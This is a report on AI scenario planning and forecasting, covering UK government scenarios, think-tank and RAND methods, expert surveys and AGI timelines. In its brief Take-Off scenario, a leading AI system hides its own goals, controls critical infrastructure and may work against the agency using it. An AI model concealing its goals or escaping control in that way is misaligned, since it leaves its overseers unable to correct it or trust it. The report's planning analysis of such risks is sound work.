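The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that seemed both important and uncertain: AI's capability, safety and adoption, who has access to it, and geopolitics. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that were incoherent or implausible, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

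The office published that set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 because AI had changed so much since the researchers built the first set in 2023. The best AI systems' time horizon for software tasks, at a 50 percent success rate, rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system, and America's lead now faced a challenge.

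The researchers rewrote all the evidence and every scenario but kept the list of uncertainties almost unchanged. After comments from reviewers, they separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without many of them losing their jobs. This brought the number of uncertainties to six. They also moved limits such as scarce computing power under capability and renamed "safety" to "security". They added one scenario with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more of the opportunities.

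The new set scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score for access means many developers compete and the best systems are open to all, while one for job displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
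| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026. In *Slow Burn*, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but progress has slowed since 2028 for lack of computing power and data, and skilled people are still better at open-ended work. Organisations give AI little autonomy, so the economic gains are small.

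In *Open Frontier*, AI has the same abilities, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Both businesses and criminals can adopt AI cheaply. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether.

*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* show why the researchers separated adoption from job losses. In both scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker can, and businesses use it heavily. In *Augmented Growth*, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms expand instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, most firms automate many of their remote jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Consumers then spend less, which cancels almost all the expected growth,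 and most of the profits go abroad.

In *Take-Off*, AI automates AI research and, from 2029, outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading system hides its own goals and already controls critical infrastructure, but officials dismiss warnings about it because the United States and China are racing each other.

### Futures missing from the UK set

Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios leaves out nearly all of them. This matters only if a missing combination would change a plan, and at least one might. No scenario in the table combines high capability with low adoption, yet that is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies if AI keeps improving quickly. A government that relied on business adoption to warn it of dangerous AI would then get no warning. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this combination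 is possible and lists its absence as a limitation.

Take-Off has a different problem, because it combines very fast progress with hidden goals and an arms race. If a plan fails in that scenario, officials cannot tell which of the three caused the failure. To find out, they would need a variant in which AI advances just as quickly but stays under control.

Users can narrow the set further. When the UK health department adapted it, officials treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only the last three scenarios, because they thought the important question for the health service was how to deploy and govern advanced AI. But without the other scenarios, they had no way of finding out how much money their plans would waste if progress slowed.

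### Two variables and ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges its scenarios around two variables. These are whether progress stays gradual or becomes rapid because AI speeds up AI research, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

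The two endings of Plateau diverge in mid-2027, when a leading company finishes training a model with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, the model disappoints and investors flee, but people keep finding modest, helpful uses for the AI they have. In the other, the model works, and a rival soon releases a similar one openly. Someone removes its safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and town halls. The better technical result therefore leads to the worse outcome, even though no one in the story has built AGI. A government that waited until AGI was near to strengthen its cyber defences would be too late.

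The method behind the two variables is more elaborate. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded every combination containing a pair or triplet of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

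Some of their reasons for discarding combinations are open to dispute. They ruled out an arms race between the United States and China before AI had greatly accelerated AI research, because they thought governments would not give AI such priority without that acceleration. But governments also race to develop unproven technologies. The United States began its atomic bomb project before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first.

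The researchers also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. They explain that they considered these less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means readers can't infer anything about the probability of disaster from the number of bad endings.

In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set of trajectories to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because the trajectories differ mainly in pace, people can easily compare them with new measurements of AI. But a planner still has to work out who would control AI in each case and how widely people would use it.

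### Testing one policy in five futures

Suppose a government wants to spend less on processing unemployment claims. Its first plan is to replace most of the staff with AI from the leading American supplier, under a ten-year contract. Officials can check where this plan would fail in each of the UK scenarios.

In Slow Burn, the AI still needs occasional help and handles sensitive judgements worse than skilled people, so the agency would have to rehire some of the staff it dismissed. It would also be overpaying, because suppliers compete mainly on price. In Open Frontier, a cheap open-weight model could do the same work. Cyberattacks are also so frequent in that scenario that an agency without staff might at some point be unable to pay anyone.

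The plan does well in Augmented Growth and, at first, in Transformation Economy, where claims surge and AI can process them without extra staff. But in Transformation Economy two American companies dominate the market, and a country's access to the best systems can depend on its relations with Washington. In Take-Off, the agency would have entrusted its payments to a system that may be working against it.

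Two changes would help in most of these futures. The agency could keep enough trained people to decide difficult cases and make payments by hand, and it could sign shorter contracts that let it switch suppliers. In Augmented Growth, both changes would mostly waste money. In Take-Off, they would make the agency less dependent on the AI but would not reduce the danger elsewhere. Scenario planners would call the revised plan *robust*, because it gives acceptable results in very different futures, even though the original plan would do better in some of them.

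### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making*, which uses a computer to test plans in thousands of futures instead of five. Planners list their options, the quantities they are unsure of and what they would count as success. They build a model that calculates how each option would turn out, and run it repeatedly with different values for the uncertain quantities. Then they look for conditions that the failures share. For example, a city's water plan might fail only when rainfall drops by more than a tenth and the population also grows quickly. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run the model again.

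One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The table gives invented yearly savings, in millions of pounds, for three ways of processing unemployment claims.

| Scenario | Replace the staff | Use AI but keep a reserve | Change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | −20 | 20 | 0 |
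| Open Frontier | −60 | 30 | 0 |
| Augmented Growth | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Transformation Economy | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Take-Off | −200 | −50 | 0 |
| *Largest regret* | *200* | *50* | *100* |

In Take-Off, an agency that had replaced its staff would lose £200 million when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is £200 million. An agency that changed nothing would have its largest regret in Augmented Growth, where it would miss savings of £100 million. The plan with a reserve is the best option in only two of the five futures, but its largest regret is £50 million, so it is the most robust by this measure.

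Reaching that answer required no probabilities, but it depends heavily on a single row. If the plan with a reserve lost £150 million in Take-Off instead of £50 million, the option of changing nothing would have the smallest maximum regret. Adding or removing an extreme scenario can therefore change the recommendation, and deciding whether to include one is partly a judgement about how likely it is.

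Planners who use the method often bring in probabilities at the end, once the question is narrower. In Augmented Growth, replacing the staff saves £30 million more than keeping a reserve, but in Take-Off it loses £150 million more. If those were the only two possible futures, officials would only need to decide whether the chance of Take-Off was above one in six.

Water planners in the American West, who have used robust decision making, have well-tested models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers lack models with validated parameters that connect AI's technical abilities to its effects on society. A computer could still simulate thousands of AI futures, but the results would be no better than the guesses that went into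 them.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend that governments use forecasts of AGI to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and advise against planning around a single date. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible, would have enormous consequences and takes a long time to prepare for, and that they do so without first agreeing on how likely it is.

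The review separates measures that are worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timetable. The first group includes hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems and tracking how quickly they improve. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming that AGI is close, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly.

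They also want different policies to depend on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI has shown it can do, since a system that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Governments can base help for workers on visible effects on employment, but they need years to set up the benefits and training schemes to deliver it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. A set of scenarios needs signposts like these. The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what they would measure to know which future they were heading towards, but it leaves the choice of measures to them.

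The first trigger may be met soon. Two working weeks are 80 hours, less than three doublings from the 12 hours that AI systems had reached by February 2026, although that figure is for tidy tasks and a 50 percent success rate. The second trigger is much harder to check. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and a company could report more than 50 percent if it counted lines of code and far less if it counted decisions about what to study. Governments would have to agree on a measure before the trigger could be useful.

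The same review warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People struggle to choose thresholds in advance, and they argue about what it means when one is crossed. Officials can follow both pieces of advice if a trigger requires them to review their plans by a certain date but leaves the conclusion to them.

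Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress in AI will continue, and do not develop a scenario of long stagnation. This is an odd gap in a review that recommends preparing for a range of futures. They also disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did most of the drafting. The researchers directed the work, checked every reference and corrected the drafts, which sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

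### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Critics object that a minister with a limited budget needs to know which scenario deserves the most money. Without estimates of likelihood, the minister may treat all five as equally likely or ignore the most unpleasant one. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each path and the decisions that lead to it.

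Scenario planners can add that any probabilities would be guesses, and that readers would focus on the most likely scenario and stop preparing for the others. The UK scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so probabilities for the five need not add up to 100 percent. But the set also sorts futures by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and someone could assign a probability to each of those three outcomes, as forecasters who favour explicit probabilities would want.

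Scenarios presented without probabilities can still imply that some are more likely than others. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to continue dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely scenarios. Readers have to connect the two statements themselves, so it would be more helpful to say this outright, even without a number.

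### Shared blind spots and quick ageing

Using several sets of scenarios gives planners only limited protection against the blind spots of any one group, because the groups are not independent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, who both study risks from AI, advised both the UK office and the Centre for Future Generations. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also gave the Centre feedback, and its researchers used figures from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for computing power. Both sets also link adoption to capability. The UK scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and the Centre left rapid adoption out of its nine questions because it expected adoption to depend largely on capability and on how developers behave. Neither set gives a detailed account of highly capable AI that spreads slowly.

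Abdelwahed and colleagues blame such gaps partly on the workshops in which experts write scenarios, because a workshop has time for only a few factors and people are drawn to familiar futures. Their program, Polyscene, takes a list of possible events and rules about what can follow what, and finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. They tested it on relations between six countries at the start of 2021. With up to five events allowed, the program found routes to war for five of the 15 pairs, including all three that did go to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. However, the researchers already knew about the wars when they built the model, so the test is weaker than a real forecast. In a second test, on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of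 January 2024. Polyscene can combine events more thoroughly than a workshop can, but a person still has to think of the events.

Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. The first UK set was about two years old when the public saw it, and its replacement came 14 months later. The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its set in April 2025 and warns that even a month or two can substantially change the outlook. Abdelwahed and colleagues also propose automation as a remedy for this problem, since an analyst can rerun a program whenever conditions change. The Government Office for Science tried to make its second set last longer by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual AI models.

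Three years after choosing the five uncertainties behind the UK scenarios, the researchers found that these still covered the main issues, although all the evidence about them needed rewriting. This suggests that officials could keep the framework and update the scores every few months, which would take much less work than writing new stories. The slow scenarios probably need updating most. In them, AI in 2030 can do programming tasks that take a skilled person days, but in February 2026 it could already do 12-hour tasks, which is a day and a half of work. Unless progress stops very soon or reliability lags far behind, AI will reach the 2030 level in programming years early, and officials who test their plans against the slow scenarios will be preparing for weaker AI than they already have.

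## The case for spreading probability over several trajectories

*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (OECD, 2026) calls all four of its trajectories plausible. A finance ministry can't tell from this how much to spend preparing for AI progress to accelerate, because "plausible" could mean a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance.

Forecasters who favour explicit probabilities argue that the ministry can't avoid judging how likely each path is. If it spends nothing on preparing for acceleration, it must think acceleration very unlikely or preparation useless, but outsiders can't tell which. Written probabilities let critics dispute the judgement and let the ministry change it when new evidence arrives. The ministry also doesn't have to rely on a single improbable path. Forecasters can get such probabilities by asking a panel, by running a simulation, or by asking what would follow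 if some earlier event happened.

### How a panel weighs three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, began surveying a panel of AI experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the panel's 339 members, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave much the same descriptions to a separate sample between October 2025 and February 2026. This sample included economists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

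| Progress | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Expert panel | Economists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, unload dishwashers in some homes | 28% | 39% | 45% |
| Moderate | Handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, drive taxis anywhere people can | 49% | 47% | 42% |
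| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finish years of research in months or days, write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | 23% | 14% | 13% |

The descriptions cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. Respondents had to choose the closest fit, so the share given to slow progress also includes futures in which progress stops.

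*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the survey's slow scenario involves a great deal of progress, which may lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the panel's researchers replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree about what AI can do today will read the same description differently.

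The survey asked what share of panel members would choose each description at the end of 2030, so the panel's percentages were not probabilities either. An expert who was certain that 30 percent would choose "slow" and 70 percent "moderate" would answer 30 and 70, while believing that "slow" had no chance of being the majority view. After critics including titotal pointed this out, the institute reworded its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid description. Anyone who treats this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress is adding an assumption. Karger and colleagues present their own figures as probabilities.

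In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts also compared AI's likely effect on society by 2040 with the effects of past technologies. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance to an effect on the scale of electricity, 24 percent to one on the scale of agriculture, and 11 percent to one as large as the rise of humans, so they thought AI as likely to exceed electricity as to match it. Among the experts who had also answered the question in 2025, 53 percent put the most probability on electricity's level. Reporting only that most popular answer would leave out the equal chance that experts, on average, gave to a larger effect.

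### A simulation with uncertain inputs

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which succeeded the model titotal had criticised. It forecasts when a company will have an *automated coder*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecaster estimates the time horizon such a system needs, and the model calculates when AI will reach it, given growth in computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research.

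Since nobody knows the right inputs, the forecaster enters a range for each. The computer runs the model many times with different values, and the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is the share of runs that do so. For a much simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that AI can now reliably do three-hour tasks, that an automated coder needs a time horizon of 1, 10 or 100 working years (2,000 hours each), and that time horizons double every four or six months. The table shows how long each combination takes.

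| Time horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 3.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 10 working years | 4.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 100 working years | 5.3 years | 8.0 years |

If all six combinations are equally likely, the median is about five years. The fastest run finishes two years before the median and the slowest three years after it, because slow growth delays every doubling.

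The real model gives a lopsided distribution for a similar reason, since computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years. The AI Futures Project told one reader that a year of disappointing progress could therefore make its forecasters less certain, by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

The results also depend on who chooses the inputs. In the December version, Lifland thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his figure to one year because, according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

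Running a simulation more times can't correct an assumption that all the runs share. A physicist who commented on the model objected to its default assumption that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially and eventually become infinite. He argued that a software engineer might do ten years' worth of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI system that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and ordinary exponential growth would be enough to reach that point. The AI Futures Project replied that AGI would have no upper limit on the length of task it could do as well as people, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. In August 2026 the group added other ways of forecasting coding automation, based on how much AI speeds up people's work and on AI companies' revenue, which makes the forecast less dependent on the disputed assumption.

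### Forecasts that depend on earlier events

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens first. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters answered such questions. In one, they estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI first matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

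Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI a 30 percent chance of matching the researchers. The chance of such an acceleration is 40 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5 percent. Once the test results are in, the forecaster can update to 40 or 5 percent, and critics can see in advance how much the tests matter.

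Conditional questions can also show what people disagree about. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of American economic growth overall and on the assumption of rapid AI progress. For the late 2040s, the economists' median was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent with rapid progress. Specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave 3.0 and 5.3 percent. Forecasts varied even more within each group than between the groups. Karger and colleagues calculate that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes from differing views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from differing views of when such AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast also rests on the distinction between when capable AI arrives and how it affects the economy.

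Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to use conditional questions to help governments choose between policies, since an official who knows only that some event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change it. But a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure the effect of the action. Forecasters might think an AI disaster more likely if governments sign a strict treaty, simply because governments would be more likely to sign one after an alarming discovery. The treaty could still reduce the danger. To isolate its effect, forecasters would have to compare worlds that were equally dangerous until governments decided whether to sign.

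### How one signpost changes a forecast

A forecaster who has put probabilities on several trajectories can calculate how much a signpost should change them. In an example with invented numbers, an official gives AI a 30 percent chance of following a slow trajectory until 2030, a 50 percent chance of a middle one and a 20 percent chance of a fast one. The signpost is an AI system completing a month-long software project on its own by the end of next year. The official thinks this has a 10 percent chance of happening on the slow trajectory, 30 percent on the middle one and 80 percent on the fast one.

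| Trajectory | Weight before | Chance of signpost | Weight × chance | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.34, which is the overall chance of seeing the signpost. If the system completes the project, the official divides each product by 0.34 to get the new weights. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities. The fast trajectory goes from the least likely to the most likely, though it still has slightly less than an even chance.

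Suppose a milestone, such as an automated coder, has a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030 on the slow trajectory, 35 percent on the middle one and 90 percent on the fast one. Before the signpost appears, the overall chance is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 + 0.2 × 90, or 37 percent. If it appears, the new weights raise the chance to 58 percent. If the year ends without it, the same method gives 26 percent.

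A good signpost is much more likely on some trajectories than on others. If the signpost's chances on the three trajectories had been 60, 70 and 80 percent, seeing it would have raised the forecast only from 37 to 40 percent. The calculation assumes that the signpost matters only as evidence of which trajectory AI is on. If the finished project attracted investment that sped up later research, the official would have to raise the milestone's chance on each trajectory as well.

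The official can also use the weights to decide whether to spend money. Suppose a £100 million programme would prevent £400 million of losses on the fast trajectory and none on the others. The programme is worth buying if the fast trajectory has more than a 25 percent chance, so the official should wait at 20 percent but pay for it at 47 percent if there is still time to set it up.

### Where published forecasts stand

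The table compares published forecasts of when AGI and similar milestones will be reached. Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers.

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | January 2026 | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |
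| Lifland, AI Futures Project | January 2026 | The same | January 2035 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI on sale outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
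| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

A less demanding Metaculus question, which does not involve the car, had a median of August 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates since January. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that in 2026 both began to expect AGI sooner, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened their timelines slightly again in August.

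The expert panel's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and most of the panel agreeing that it has. The median expert gives this condition an 80 percent chance of being met. If it is met, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, with an even chance only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since they combine medians from two separate questions.

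Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread. Kokotajlo's AGI has to match top experts, while the panel's has to beat 90% of professionals. His standard of ability is therefore at least as high, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. The panel's conditions on price and availability might account for a few of those years, but most of the gap has to come from different beliefs about how quickly AI will improve.

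### How wording changes the answers

Forecasts should differ when their definitions differ. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey, asked experts about five kinds of transformative AI and reports that the less extreme kinds had the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. AI Impacts' results are harder to defend. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks, but the researchers' median for occupations was 69 years later than for tasks.

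Sarma and colleagues say that automating all labour would take longer because businesses would also have to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It adds that researching AI and forecasting it are different skills. Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, a survey's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

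Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. *A major flaw* cites this as a reason for caution about the institute's AI panel. The panel's researcher replied that people have special difficulty with tiny probabilities, so the example is weaker evidence about questions with answers between 20 and 50 percent.

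Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking the same question in several ways and publishing all the answers. They can also repeat a question with identical wording, because a change in the answers may be informative even if the answers themselves are not. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both changes show that researchers had come to expect faster progress, though a planner should not rely on either date.

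### When an average hides two camps

If half of a panel gives a milestone a 5 percent chance and the other half gives it 85 percent, the average is 45 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues came fairly close to this split on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Their median was 60 percent, but a quarter said more than 81 percent and another quarter said less than 30 percent. Across the questions that let experts express their own uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation.

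Forecasters can preserve disagreement by pooling whole distributions instead of averaging single numbers. Karger and colleagues used both approaches on economists' forecasts of economic growth from 2025 to 2029 under rapid AI progress. The median of the low estimates and the median of the high ones gave a range of 1.2 to 5.5 percent a year. Pooling the distributions widened it to 1.2 to 6.4 percent, because this kept the forecasts of economists who expected unusually fast growth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* follows individual forecasters because a group's average can shift when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind.

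A pooled distribution still doesn't show why people disagree. Someone who thinks slow-moving institutions limit AI's effects would barely change an economic forecast after the month-long software project in the example, while someone who expects a research feedback loop would change it a lot. A forecaster who keeps these two models separate and gives each a weight can work out what each implies and look for an observation on which they differ, which would be impossible after averaging them at the start.

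### Whether the numbers are too precise

A probability such as 23 percent is a judgement that could easily have been 15 or 35 percent, even though it looks like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes also applies to estimates of catastrophic risk. A single outcome can't show who is right, because a forecaster who gave an event a 37 percent chance can claim to have been reasonable whether or not it happens.

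Planners can respond by using ranges and checking whether the decision changes within them. The official began with a 20 percent chance of the fast trajectory. If it had been 10 percent, with the rest divided between the other two trajectories in the same proportion as before, seeing the signpost would have raised it to 28 percent. The £100 million programme would still have been worth buying only after the signpost. Any starting figure between 10 and 25 percent leads to the same two decisions, so the official doesn't need to defend exactly 20. At 30 percent, the official should buy the programme at once, so it is worth arguing about whether the figure is 20 or 30.

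Ranges do not help with a future that nobody has listed. If the official divides all the probability among three trajectories, every other possibility gets zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. The official can reserve some probability, perhaps 10 percent, for "none of these", but can't say how likely the signpost would be in a future that no one has described. If events keep occurring that were improbable on all three trajectories, the official should write new trajectories instead of continuing to adjust the weights.

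## Has AI so far behaved like earlier technologies?

A forecaster who takes both the slow-diffusion view and the feedback-loop view seriously needs observations that the two predict differently. These are harder to find than one might expect from such a heated dispute. In July 2025, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three *AI 2027* co-authors to write a joint statement. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

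### What both sides expect before 2029

The statement's central concept is *strong AGI*, meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides regard AI as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. When it automates part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically.

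Both sides thought it possible that AI would outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029, and they expected the world at the start of that year to look basically as it did when they wrote. The *AI 2027* side only barely agreed to this, since its members' medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

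Slow change before 2029 is therefore only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view over that of *AI 2027*. Suppose a forecaster gives the two views equal weight and thinks slow change has a 90 percent chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and an 80 percent chance if *AI 2027* is right. Seeing slow change should raise the forecaster's probability that Narayanan and Kapoor are right from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

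Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

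The statement names no comparable event that would change the *AI 2027* authors' minds. A footnote also allows that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives. One reader asked both sides what they would need to see in the next two or three years to change their views. They had no list yet, but said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two futures apart.

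### How fast people took it up

In 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, government surveyors asked Americans whether they used a computer for their job. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of people aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI. The table adds figures for all uses of the PC and the internet from the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* and The Harvard Crimson (2024).

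| Technology | Time since first mass-market product | Adults who used it at all | Workers who used it for their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20% | 25% |
| Internet | 2 years | 20% | No separate figure |
| Generative AI | Just under 2 years | 45% | 33% |

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that generative AI use had risen to 62 percent of adults and 45 percent of workers by May 2026.

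Generative AI's lead over the PC in workplace adoption is small enough to depend on how the researchers process their data. The February 2025 edition of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that nearly 40 percent of adults used generative AI in late 2024 and concluded that workers had adopted it as fast as the PC. The latest edition, published in 2026, gives 45 percent for the same period and concludes that workers adopted it faster. Both editions report a much larger lead in overall use.

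AI has spread faster than the PC did, but technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, so this alone does not make AI an exception to history. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that a technology took around 40 years to reach 70 percent of American households in 1900, and around 17 years in 2000. This trend leaves out technologies that never reached 70 percent. Epoch AI thinks AI is probably spreading faster than even this trend predicts.

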